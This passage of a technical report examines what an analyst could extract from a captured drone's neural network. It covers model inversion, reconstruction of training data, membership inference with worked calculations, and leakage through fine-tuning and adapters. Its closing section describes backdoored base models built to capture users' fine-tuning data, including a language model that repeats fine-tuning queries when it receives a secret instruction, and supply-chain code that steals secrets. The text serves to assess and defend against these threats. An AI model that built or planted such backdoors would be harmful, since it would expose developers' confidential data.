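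| Dogs, sorted by breed | Photographs of animal faces | 81.98% | 74.58% |

Gemini made far too few mistakes to explain these gaps. On real photographs it recognised 94 percent of matching pairs and rejected 96 percent of non-matching pairs. The dog result is the most relevant to a vehicle recogniser, because a breed, like a type of tank, covers many individuals. A reconstruction succeeds there if it looks like the breed, so it shows a typical dog rather than a particular one.

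*DiffMI* (2025), which presents another attack on face recognition, defends scoring reconstructed images with models that the attack did not use, because an image that several independent systems accept as the same person could let an attacker impersonate that person. This reasoning is fair when the target is a face recognition system. In the military case, such an image might help someone design a decoy, but every recogniser could accept an image of a tank that shows the engine in the wrong place.

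Other work suggests that researchers have underestimated the leak by using weak attacks. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the quantity that a standard attack maximises and made its steps ten times larger. Measured success on one face dataset rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. Against one defence, it rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent. Measured success also depended on the classifier used to judge the pictures. For the same set, it was 43 percent with one classifier and 90 percent with another.

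Both criticisms can be true, because a better attack can produce more true likenesses and more false ones. Smith and colleagues still scored the pictures with classifiers, so their higher success rates may count many pictures that Gemini would have rejected. Published success rates are a poor guide to how much of a secret signature an analyst could recover.

Torp and colleagues found that, among the defences they studied most closely, models that were harder to fool with tiny changes to an image were also easier to invert. Smith and colleagues found a looser form of this relationship across a wider range of models. Weapons developers who harden a recogniser against deceptive patterns may therefore make its classes easier to reconstruct.

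### Solving for the training images

Near-copies of training images have come from a different method. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, relied on a mathematical result about certain networks that learn to separate two classes. If training continues long enough, the final weights *w* approximately satisfy, up to an overall scale,

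*w* = Σᵢ λᵢ *y*ᵢ ∇f(*x*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the training images *x*ᵢ. The label *y*ᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and f(*x*) is the network's output. The gradient ∇f(*x*ᵢ) gives how much a slight change in each weight would change the output for image *i*. The non-negative number λᵢ sets how much that image contributes to the sum. The network's weights are a weighted sum of gradients, one from each training image.

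In the simplest case, a model with no hidden layers, the output is the sum of each pixel times its weight, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the image itself. If the model is trained on two classes with one image in each, its weights are a multiple of one image minus a multiple of the other, and an analyst who displayed the weights as an image would see both.

In a deeper network, the gradient depends on the image in a more complicated way, so the analyst has to search for the images. A program starts with random images and random values of λ, computes the sum on the right-hand side, and adjusts the images and values until the sum matches the copied weights.

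Haim and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from networks with three fully connected layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They trained each network on 500 small images, either photographs of animals and vehicles or handwritten digits. They recovered dozens of slightly noisy but clearly recognisable training images from each network.

The conditions were unusually favourable:

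- Training passed over the images a million times, until the error was almost zero. Very small starting weights in the first layer also helped.
- The method could only recover images near the boundary between the classes, because λ is zero for the rest.
- Larger training sets made recovery harder, and convolutional networks proved difficult enough that the team left them for later.
- The attack produced about 100,000 candidate images per network, and the researchers found the best ones by comparing them with the real training set. An enemy analyst could not do that.

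In this kind of reconstruction, each weight provides one equation and each pixel value is an unknown. The photograph network had about 4 million weights for 1.5 million pixel values, but the example recogniser's 25 million weights would provide enough equations for only about 76 of its 20,000 images. The count is only a rough guide, because images far from the boundary drop out of the sum and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) proposes an algorithm that uses such regularities.

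*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the attack to models with more than two classes. But *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that such attacks only work on models trained on up to a few thousand examples, and mostly on simple fully connected networks.

It is also unclear when the equation has only one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that infinitely many false training sets can fit the same weights if the analyst knows nothing about the images. For instance, when two training images of the same class activate the same neurons, a suitable average can replace both and still satisfy the equation. In their experiments, the attack worked less well when the analyst knew less about the possible pixel values. The preprocessing settings on a captured drone could supply some of that knowledge, since they show how the owner scaled the pixels.

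*Data Reconstruction* (2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion for some two-layer networks whose neurons apply a polynomial of degree three or higher instead of ReLU. If the width of these networks meets moderate conditions, the equation determines the training examples exactly. The averaging trick fails for them because the gradient no longer changes in proportion to the image. Neither result establishes whether training images can be reconstructed from a deep convolutional recogniser.

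### Models that repeat their training data

The strongest evidence that neural networks memorise records comes from generative models, which produce text or images instead of class names. Haim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models completed sentences with sensitive text from their training data. Torp and colleagues cite work that similarly extracted training data from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

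A long passage that matches a training record word for word is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Confirming the match doesn't require a second classifier, and no outside generator could have supplied the details. An attacker without the original must still decide which outputs are copies. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that this step amounts to membership inference.

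*Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a generator trained on X-rays with handwritten notes or identifiable implants, which might occasionally produce a picture very like one of the originals. A target recogniser can't do this, because it outputs only names, positions and probabilities. The risk would arise if a developer trained a generator on secret thermal footage to make extra training pictures. That generator could reveal far more than the recogniser, but there would be no reason to put it on a drone.

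### Thermal and radar recognisers

The experiments above used faces, dogs, digits and small colour photographs. The example recogniser has 12 classes with about 1,700 images in each, whereas the 2015 face models had only seven per class, so inverting it would at best give typical images of each class. Tanks of one type vary less than aeroplanes in general, which helps the analyst. But their heat patterns change, so a reconstruction could combine a cold engine with sun-warmed armour even if no training image did.

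A close likeness of one object is plausible only where a class contains a single object, such as a particular warship in a naval recogniser.

The analyst would also need a suitable generator. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), which concerns a related attack on models during training, notes that generator-based methods typically require images close to the private ones. An army could train a generator on footage from its own thermal cameras, and for radar it could start with the public MSTAR images. This generator would be best at drawing vehicles the army already has. For a secret foreign vehicle, it would have to fill the gaps with features of familiar ones, and the result might look just as convincing.

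If every vehicle the generator was trained on had its engine at the back, it might draw a rear hot spot on a new vehicle whose engine is at the front. The analyst could repeat the attack with a different generator and trust only the features that appear both times. More simply, the analyst could take one thermal picture, move the hot spot from back to front, and see which version the recogniser assigns to the new vehicle's class with higher confidence. That could reveal an important part of the signature without reconstructing any image.

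Published methods seem unable to recover near-copies of the example's secret images, because the recogniser is convolutional, its training set is too large, and its weights started from a public base model instead of from very small values. A small network trained from scratch on a few hundred secret images would be at much greater risk, especially if training continued until it made no mistakes on them.

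## How can someone tell whether a particular record was used in training?

In membership inference, the analyst already has an image and wants to know whether the owner trained the model on it. This is a smaller task than reconstructing a secret image. On well-trained image classifiers, the best attacks give confident results for very few records, and the most exposed records tend to be unusual. An analyst with hundreds of images from one source may be able to combine weak evidence from each.

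### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the problem as a game between a model's owner and an attacker:

1. The owner draws a training set from a larger population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The owner secretly flips a coin. On heads, the owner picks a record from the training set, called a member. On tails, the owner picks a fresh record from the same population, called a non-member.
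3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label. The attacker can also query the model and draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record is a member.

An attacker can do better than random guessing because training raises the model's confidence more on the training records than on other records. Some of what the model learns from a picture of a tank, such as the shape of the turret, also helps with other pictures. Other details, such as the mud on that tank, help only with that picture. If the model learns many such details, it becomes more confident on its training pictures than on new ones, which is called overfitting.

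The survey by Jegorova and colleagues cites attacks that were right more than 70 percent of the time when models were over 12 percentage points more accurate on training data than on new data. When the gap was above 25 points, some attacks were right up to 100 percent of the time. Preventing overfitting doesn't remove the risk entirely, because a model can memorise individual records before it starts to overfit. Differential privacy addresses the problem more directly by mathematically limiting how much one record can change the trained model.

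The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and guesses that the record was used in training if the loss is low. However, a clear side view of a tank will have a low loss whether or not the owner trained on it, while a tank half hidden by smoke may have a high loss even after training. The analyst therefore needs to know what loss to expect for this particular picture if it was used in training and if it wasn't.

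### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' attack estimates those expected scores by experiment. To test one picture, the analyst would:

1. collect images similar to the owner's and train many reference models on random selections of them, half with the picture and half without it;
2. record the probability *p* that each reference model gives to the correct class, and convert it to log-odds, which roughly follow a bell curve;
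3. calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each group;
4. run the picture through the captured model and convert the result in the same way;
5. divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

Suppose the models trained with the picture have a mean score of 4 (a probability of about 98 percent), and those trained without it have a mean of 2 (about 88 percent). Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The captured model scores 4.5, so the likelihood ratio is

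Λ = exp(−(4.5 − 4)² / 2) / exp(−(4.5 − 2)² / 2) = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

A score of 4.5 is about 20 times as likely if the picture was in the training set as if it wasn't. If the analyst started with even odds, as in the game, the picture is now about 95 percent likely to be a member. If only one candidate picture in 100 is a member, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 20 to 99, which makes the picture only about 17 percent likely to be a member.

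Most of the work is in training the reference models, but the analyst can reuse them. If each model trains on a random half of the candidate pictures, every picture is in about half of the training sets, so one batch of models can test them all. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for most of their tests and found diminishing returns beyond 64. Their models for small photographs took six minutes each to train, or about a day for all 256. If each model took five hours, training 256 on one machine would take 53 days. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that they got better results with less than 5 percent of the usual computation by training a small number of models to imitate the target. A state laboratory would have enough computing power for either method.

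Finding suitable images may be harder than finding the computing power. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the attack worked just as well when the reference models and the target shared no training images, if both sets came from the same source. It became weaker when the reference models' images came from a different source, and an enemy trying to substitute for a secret thermal collection would probably have to use such images. A somewhat different architecture made less difference.

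### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge these attacks by how often they guessed correctly on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show why this is a poor measure. One identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05 percent of the time about everybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first gives an attacker useful information.

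The simple loss attack has a similar problem. On a model that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, it was right about 60 percent of the time. But it was right only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. Its higher average came from identifying non-members, since a picture with a very high loss almost certainly wasn't in the training set.

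Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent, and measuring the true-positive rate, the share of members that the attack identifies. In the tank example, a non-member scores above 5.09 once in 1,000 times, so a threshold of 5.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. A member scores above that threshold about 14 percent of the time, which is the true-positive rate.

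By this measure, the loss attack found none of the members in the photograph test. The likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4 percent, even though its average accuracy, 63.8 percent, was only slightly higher than the loss attack's. An older attack, which produced high-confidence results only for unusual pictures, found 2.2 percent with an average accuracy of just 53.5 percent.

### Image classifiers

More recent tests suggest the attack is much weaker against carefully trained models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues (2026) repeated it on models trained in several ways. To reduce overfitting, they rotated, recoloured and spliced together the training pictures, and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. They also fine-tuned a public base model instead of training from scratch. The table gives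 the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, where random guessing would find 0.1 percent.

| Images | Standard training | Stronger measures against overfitting | Those measures and a public base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | 0.27% | not tested | 0.11% |

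This protection also improved accuracy on new pictures, which rose from 93.6 to 97 percent for the ten-class photographs. The best warning sign was the loss on new pictures divided by the loss on training pictures, which fell from 71 to 1.4. Someone checking only accuracy would have missed most of the problem, because the standard model was only about six percentage points less accurate on new pictures than on its training pictures.

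Even the 0.5 percent true-positive rate overstates the attack's usefulness if few of the candidates are members. Suppose an analyst has 2 million pictures that include all 20,000 of the example recogniser's training images. The attack would correctly flag about 100 members. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would also flag 1,980 non-members, so about 95 percent of the pictures it flagged would not be training images.

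The analyst could demand stronger evidence, but choosing a cut-off is difficult without known members and non-members of the captured model's training set. Jebreel and Sánchez set the cut-off using reference models alone and aimed for one false alarm in 100,000. If one candidate in 100 was a member, on average 95 percent of the pictures flagged were real members when the model had standard training. The share fell to 67 percent with stronger measures against overfitting, and to 49 percent when a public base model was used as well. In that last case, the attack found less than 0.1 percent of the members.

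The list of flagged pictures also varied between runs. The team repeated the experiment 12 times, changing only the random choices made in training. The attack flagged 4,833 pictures at least once, but only 367 in all 12 runs. The ranking of pictures from most to least exposed was much more stable, so the attack is better at showing an owner which pictures are at risk than at proving that a particular picture was used in training.

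Carlini and colleagues found that pictures unlike the rest of the training set were the easiest to identify as training data. When they added 1,000 unusual images to a set of 50,000, pictures from a slightly different source were easier to identify than ordinary ones, and deliberately mislabelled pictures were the easiest. A thermal image of the only prototype of a vehicle, in a training set of ordinary tanks, could be at much greater risk than the average image.

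The test closest to drone footage used aerial photographs. Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, attacked models that classified these photographs by scene type. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.7 percent of members (images used in training) on one dataset and 7.1 percent on another. The 8.7 percent figure is very rough because it comes from the smaller dataset, which had only 1,470 images to divide between members and non-members, so the false-positive rate allowed at most one false alarm per model. The result still suggests that aerial images offer no special protection when the training set is small.

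It isn't clear how much more an analyst can learn from a model's weights than from its answers. Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier work in which access to the weights helped only slightly. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial gains at low false-positive rates from a more active method. The method uses the model's internal signals to build a new image from the candidate image, exaggerating the difference between members and non-members, and then runs an existing attack on the new image.

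Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Test*, also used internal signals to tell whether a picture had been used in training. Their detector was right 70 to 80 percent of the time on an even mix of training pictures and other pictures. But they designed the test for an auditor working with the model's owner, and they trained the detector on pictures they already knew were in or out of the training data, which an enemy normally could not do.

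### Object detectors

Drones generally need object detectors, for which there is much less evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (Park and Kang, 2020) presented the first membership inference attack on them. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes around each object before discarding the duplicates, and these boxes tend to agree more closely on training images. Park and Kang drew the boxes on a blank canvas, with brighter boxes for higher confidence, and trained a second network to tell from the pattern whether an image had been used in training. It was right 71 percent of the time on one kind of detector and 67 percent on another.

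Those are average accuracies, so they have the same weakness as the old results for classifiers. No one seems to have published a true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate for a realistic target detector.

*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the time a YOLO detector takes to process a picture. The detector takes longer to discard duplicate bounding boxes when there are more of them, so the delay gives some information about what it found. The researchers trained a detector on 2,000 pictures of people and compared its timings on those pictures with its timings on 2,000 others. The attack was meant to determine whether a whole set of images, such as all the pictures of one person, was in the training data. An analyst with the copied weights could look at the boxes directly, but timing might still be useful on a device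 whose model stayed encrypted.

### Language and video models

Large language models are usually harder targets than image classifiers. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that developers train language models on enormous datasets and pass over each record only a few times, so a single record leaves a weaker trace. The paper is the first systematic study of membership inference on models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. It examines leaks through both the robot's visible actions and the model's internal signals.

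For models that answer questions about video, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC in the high 0.6s for an attack that uses only the generated answers. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record that wasn't used in training, so 0.5 is chance. The result shows that membership affects the answers, but AUC is another average and doesn't show that the attack can identify any particular video with confidence. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, argues that people greatly underestimate the risk for language models, especially fine-tuned ones.

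Many earlier results for language models are in dispute because of how researchers chose the test records. It is hard to be certain whether a model trained on a given text, so some researchers treated articles from before the model's training as members of the training set and articles about later events as non-members. An attack can separate these two groups by the names and dates in them, without detecting any trace of training. *Unpacking multimodal data leakage* reports that a classifier with no access to the model reached an AUC of nearly 1 on most membership benchmarks. It proposes that any real attack should have to beat such a classifier. High scores on the flawed benchmarks are therefore not evidence of a leak, but they don't show that the models are safe either.

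An analyst studying a captured drone could easily mistake a difference between two sets of images for evidence that one set was used in training. If the suspected training images are from winter and the comparison images are from summer, a difference in scores may only show that the model works better in snow.

### When would the answer matter in war?

All of these attacks require the analyst to already have the record, or something very close to it. A positive result can show that the enemy had the record too, which sometimes points to a source or shows that the enemy observed a particular event. It doesn't reveal anything new about the record's contents.

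In a plausible but hypothetical case, an army suspects that the enemy has been recording the thermal video its reconnaissance drones send back by radio. The army has its own copies of the video from every flight. If it captured an enemy recogniser, it could test the recogniser on frames that the drones transmitted and on frames from similar flights that they only stored on board. If the transmitted frames score consistently higher than the reference models predict for non-members, and the stored frames don't, the enemy has probably trained on intercepted video. The army would then know that it needed better encryption and that the enemy had seen what those flights showed.

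This question concerns many frames, so the analyst can combine their evidence. Suppose training on a frame raises its score by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. For a frame that was in the training set, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio then averages 0.3² / 2, or 0.045, which is very weak evidence by itself. If the frames are independent, the logarithms add up, so 200 frames give a total of about 9 and a combined likelihood ratio of about 8,100. An army that initially put the chance of interception and training at 1 in 100 would now put it at about 99 percent.

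In practice the evidence would be weaker. Two hundred consecutive frames of the same tank are nearly identical, so they provide far less evidence than 200 separate scenes. The enemy may also have used only a few of the frames, or recorded them with interference that changed their appearance. A negative result would not show that the radio link was secure, because the enemy could have watched the video without training on it.

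An army could also buy a commercial satellite image of its own base that the enemy might have bought, and test whether the enemy's model was trained on it. A positive result would suggest that the enemy knew what was parked there that day. But the test relies on a single image, so it would probably work only if the image was unusual or the enemy had trained the model badly.

Membership inference doesn't help an army find out whether an enemy aircraft has photographed its hidden ammunition depot, because the army doesn't have the enemy's photograph to test. It could take its own pictures of the depot, but they would differ in angle, light and sensor, and a high score might only mean that the model recognises depots in general.

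*Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) studies attackers who have only part of a record. It also cites a method that tests many possible records within a specified range and combines the scores. These methods might help an analyst who has a cropped copy of a photograph, but are unlikely to help one who doesn't know whether the photograph exists.

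## What leaks when a public model is adapted with military data?

The example recogniser started as a public model, which an enemy can also download. Subtracting the public model's weights from those recovered from the drone leaves only the changes made by training on the 20,000 secret images. Most of the attacks described so far did not use the public model as a reference.

Developers fine-tune because labelled pictures of the right vehicles are scarce and training from scratch is expensive. A base model has already learned about edges, textures and shapes from a huge number of ordinary photographs. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) note that reusing such a model often gives good results with a small training set and less computing power. Both advantages suit the Ukrainian developers CSIS described.

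### Subtracting the base model

The simplest case is one training step on one image. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and the image produces the input (3, 1, 2). The output errors, meaning how quickly the loss rises as each output rises, are 0.5 and −0.2. The learning rate, or step size, is 0.1. Each weight then changes by

Δ*w* = −0.1 × output error × input

| | Input 3 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
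|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the first output (error 0.5) | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Weights for the second output (error −0.2) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Both rows are multiples of (3, 1, 2), so the analyst learns the input but not its scale or sign. Most layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each output. The biases change by −0.1 times the errors, which gives −0.05 and 0.02. Dividing the first row by −0.05 gives exactly (3, 1, 2), the layer's input, which is the picture if this is the first layer of a fully connected network.

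This no longer works if the same step includes a second image. If the second image's input is (1, 4, 0) and its errors are −0.3 and 0.4, the combined change has rows (−0.12, 0.07, −0.10) and (0.02, −0.14, 0.04). Neither row is a multiple of either input. The analyst has eight numbers, six from the weight changes and two from the bias changes, but needs to find ten: two inputs of three numbers each and four errors.

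The example recogniser was trained on 20,000 images, with many passes over them. With plain gradient descent, the change in the first layer's weights is still a weighted sum of inputs. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* uses this to narrow the search for training data in small networks. In deeper layers, the inputs change as the earlier layers learn. A convolutional layer adds up changes from many patches of each image, and common training methods such as Adam rescale each weight's step separately, so the rows lose their simple proportions.

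An attacker who sees the update from each training step can recover much more of the training data than one who sees only the final model. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) reports almost perfect recovery of text from the updates that participants send while training a model jointly. Subtracting the public model's weights from a captured drone's gives only the sum of all the updates. Even that sum is unavailable for the last layer, because the engineers replaced the public layer with a new one and probably never published its random starting values.

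Rounding to 8 bits hides more. Fine-tuning often moves the weights only slightly. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a fine-tuning run on a multilingual text model that moved the weights by a distance of 6.34, or 0.44 percent of their overall size of 1,427.2 by the same measure. If a typical weight in the example recogniser is 0.1, the same percentage change would move it by 0.00044. The 8-bit levels in the earlier example were about 0.004 apart, so only about one weight in nine would end up on a different level.

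This share depends heavily on the model and the task. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports that training on one set of questions changed weights in three language models by an average of 13 to 26 percent of their size, although very small weights can inflate such an average. Rounding errors tend to cancel when an analyst compares millions of weights, so rounding should obscure individual pictures much more than general facts about the training set. There seems to be no published test of this on a target recogniser.

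### Low-rank adapters

Many developers don't change the base model's weights at all. They train a low-rank adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product they add to a large one. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the usual form, which without its scaling factor is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. *B* might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Together they contain 16,000 weights, 1.6 percent as many as *W*. The number 8 is the adapter's rank.

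The one-step change above fits into an adapter of rank 1, with *B* = (−0.05, 0.02) and *A* = (3, 1, 2). Here *A* is the training input. A real adapter is much harder to read, because training starts *A* from random numbers and then mixes in many examples.

Adapters are now the standard way to customise large language models, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), and public sites host hundreds of thousands of them. An army could also find them convenient, because it could install one base model on every device and send out a small file for each region. But that file would contain the whole change to the base model, so an enemy who captured it would not need to subtract the base model's weights from the adapted model's to find the change.

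*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) found that the magnitude of an adapter's weights closely tracks the number of images it was trained on. The method was off by an average of 0.36 images across more than 2,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. People usually make such personalised adapters from a few pictures of one person or object, so this precision would not carry over to a training set of 20,000 images.

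*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can identify the subject area of an adapter's training data, even for datasets the classifier was not trained on. The adapted model's internal values and generated text were more informative than statistics on the weights, which suggests that an analyst would learn more by running a captured adapter as well as inspecting it.

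### Language models can repeat what they learned

An army might fine-tune a language model on intelligence reports and install it on a computer at a command post. The risk of a leak is greater than for a recogniser, because the language model can output text from those reports.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, subtract the base model's predictions from the fine-tuned model's. They start the model with an empty prompt or a word such as "The", and choose each next word using the score

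(1 + β) log *p*(tuned) − β log *p*(base)

With β = 1, this favours words whose probability rose in fine-tuning. Suppose the base model gives "bridge" a probability of 1 percent and the tuned model gives it 10 percent, while both give "the" 20 percent. Ordinary sampling from the tuned model would choose "the" twice as often as "bridge". The new score makes "bridge" five times as likely as "the".

The team tested this on 20 models that other researchers had trained on documents about invented facts. For 16 of them, the method recovered an average of at least two specific details, such as exact names or numbers, from 50 generated texts. The method needs the two models' output probabilities but not their weights. The conditions were favourable because many documents in each training set covered the same few facts. A grid reference that appeared once in a large collection of reports would be much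 harder to extract. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks words by a similar difference to find out what a model was fine-tuned for.

With the weights, an analyst can also compare the two models' activations, the intermediate values they compute. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on unrelated web text. They averaged the differences over the first few words and translated the result into related words. They gave these words to an AI agent, along with text generated by exaggerating the difference. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions. The first agent gave a good description of the specific details in 30 percent of cases,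 compared with 1 percent for the second.

Training on varied conversations left little or no trace, so the method works best on models trained for one narrow job, as a military model might be.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public text for a substitute training set. They had the recovered model label each candidate passage and calculated how training on that passage would change the base model's last layer. They then picked passages one at a time so that the combined change pointed from the base weights towards the recovered ones. They selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages this way and trained a new model on them. The table compares its accuracy with that of two other models, one trained on 1,000 random passages with the same kind of labels and one trained on the real data.

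| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen using the weights | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news into 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sort encyclopedia entries into 14 types | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judge film reviews as good or bad | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The weights helped to find useful passages, but the passages were not copies of the secret text. On a measure of distance in meaning, the chosen passages scored 1.07 from the real news data and random ones 1.11, while 1,000 genuine articles would have scored about 0.69. The candidate passages also have to be reasonably similar to the real data. Accuracy fell to 36 percent when Morris and colleagues searched film reviews for a substitute for the news articles. The method worked better when the candidates included some of the real training data, so it could help an enemy find leaked documents in a large collection.

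The weight difference can also help with property inference. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used it in *WARP* to estimate what share of the training examples came from each category. They blended the base and tuned weights into 15 intermediate models, then measured how strongly examples from each category would have pushed each blend towards the tuned model. Their best estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for one small language model and 10.4 for another, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares.

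Those estimates required fine-tuning other models on known mixtures, as in ordinary property inference. A version without this step was off by 8.6 and 12.7 points. An analyst could try this version on a thermal recogniser to estimate the share of night images. But Huang and colleagues drew their test examples from the same source as the secret data, which an enemy with a different camera could not do.

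### Evidence on image recognisers

A recogniser can't output its training images, so the analyst has to reconstruct them. Oz and colleagues did this for a common design in which a large public model turns each image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and developers train only a small network to classify the embeddings.

This arrangement makes reconstruction easier in one respect, because it reduces the number of unknowns. Each picture had about 150,000 pixel values, nearly 200 times as many values as its embedding. Oz and colleagues first recovered embeddings with the method of Haim and colleagues, which treats the trained weights as a sum of contributions from the training examples. They then searched for pictures that the public model would turn into those embeddings.

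The main tests used small networks trained on 100 photographs, either of food or of animals and plants. Many reconstructions clearly resembled particular training photographs. Most of the networks were more than 95 percent accurate on new pictures, so the attack can work on models that perform well.

Oz and colleagues also picked out good reconstructions without the real training images, which Haim and colleagues had needed. They grouped 25,000 candidate embeddings by similarity and made pictures only from the averages of the 45 largest groups. Each picture took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so an enemy could make all 45 in a day.

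The example recogniser would be a poor target for this attack. Convolutional base models were harder to invert, and the attack struggled when the added network had only a single layer. Oz and colleagues did not test models whose developers had retrained every weight. However, the attack recovered embeddings from training sets of up to 2,000 images, so a few hundred secret photographs used to adapt a public model of a more easily inverted type could be at risk.

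The best results from subtracting starting weights come from unusual networks whose weights barely move in training. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reports that an attack by Loo and colleagues reconstructed 95.2 percent of a small training set from a network 4,096 neurons wide, but only 23.2 percent when the width was 1,024. Refael and colleagues point out that the theory behind the attack assumes an infinitely wide network.

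There is also evidence that weight differences in image models reflect the new task. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) identifies such differences in CLIP, a public image model, after fine-tuning that included a task with charts. Identifying them is still far from reconstructing a chart. Minder and colleagues found partly readable traces in models that handle both images and text, but those models can answer in words, whereas a target recogniser can output only its 12 classes.

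Starting from a public model can protect individual training images, since it made membership inference less effective in the tests by Jebreel and Sánchez described earlier. An analyst with both the public and adapted models could compare their losses on a suspected training image, but this test is cruder than the likelihood-ratio attack.

### Base models built to capture data

These results assume that nobody has tampered with the base model. Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that a publisher can alter a base model before release so that it stores images from its users' fine-tuning data.

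The attack uses the same division as the one-step example. The attacker sets some neurons so that each responds to very few inputs. When a training image activates one, the update adds the image, scaled by some factor, to the neuron's weights and adds the same factor to its bias. The update also turns the neuron off permanently, so later images cannot overwrite the first. After training, the attacker subtracts the original weights from the trained ones and divides by the change in the bias to recover the image.

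In a small network, Feng and Tramèr built 64 of these traps, and most of the images they recovered were almost indistinguishable from the originals. A trap closes properly only if the model misclassifies the image that triggers it. The attacker can arrange this in all but about one in *C* cases, where *C* is the number of classes, so with 12 classes, 64 well-placed traps would capture about 59 images. The attack also recovered recognisable greyscale pictures from a larger, widely used type of image model, and nearly perfect copies of some sentences from BERT, a language model fine-tuned to sort questions by type. The traps reduced the accuracy of both models.

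An enemy would have to persuade the developer to use the tampered model and then capture the device. No public report describes this happening with a weapon. Feng and Tramèr assumed that the developer retrains all the weights by plain gradient descent, and they left adapters for later work. Rounding the weights to 8 bits would make the stored pictures coarser.

Later work extends the threat to models that generate text and to the software used in training:

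- *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a tampered language model that learns to repeat its users' fine-tuning queries when it receives a secret instruction.
- *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) concerns program code that comes with a downloaded model and picks out secrets such as access keys during training.
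- *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses compromised open-source components to hide training images in a classifier's weights. The attacker decodes these images directly, without having to search for plausible ones.

The last of these matters for platforms such as Avengers Labs, which run outside companies' training code on secret images. Malicious code could smuggle images out inside the model. A tenth of the example's 25-megabyte weight file could hold 50 pictures compressed to 50 kilobytes each. The platform's operators would therefore need to inspect submitted code and base models as well as restrict downloads.

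*Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a separate paper with the same main title as Feng and Tramèr's, recommends that publishers provide checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Checksums would reveal whether someone had altered a copy of the model after its release, but not whether the original publisher had tampered with it beforehand.

### Do the countermeasures work?

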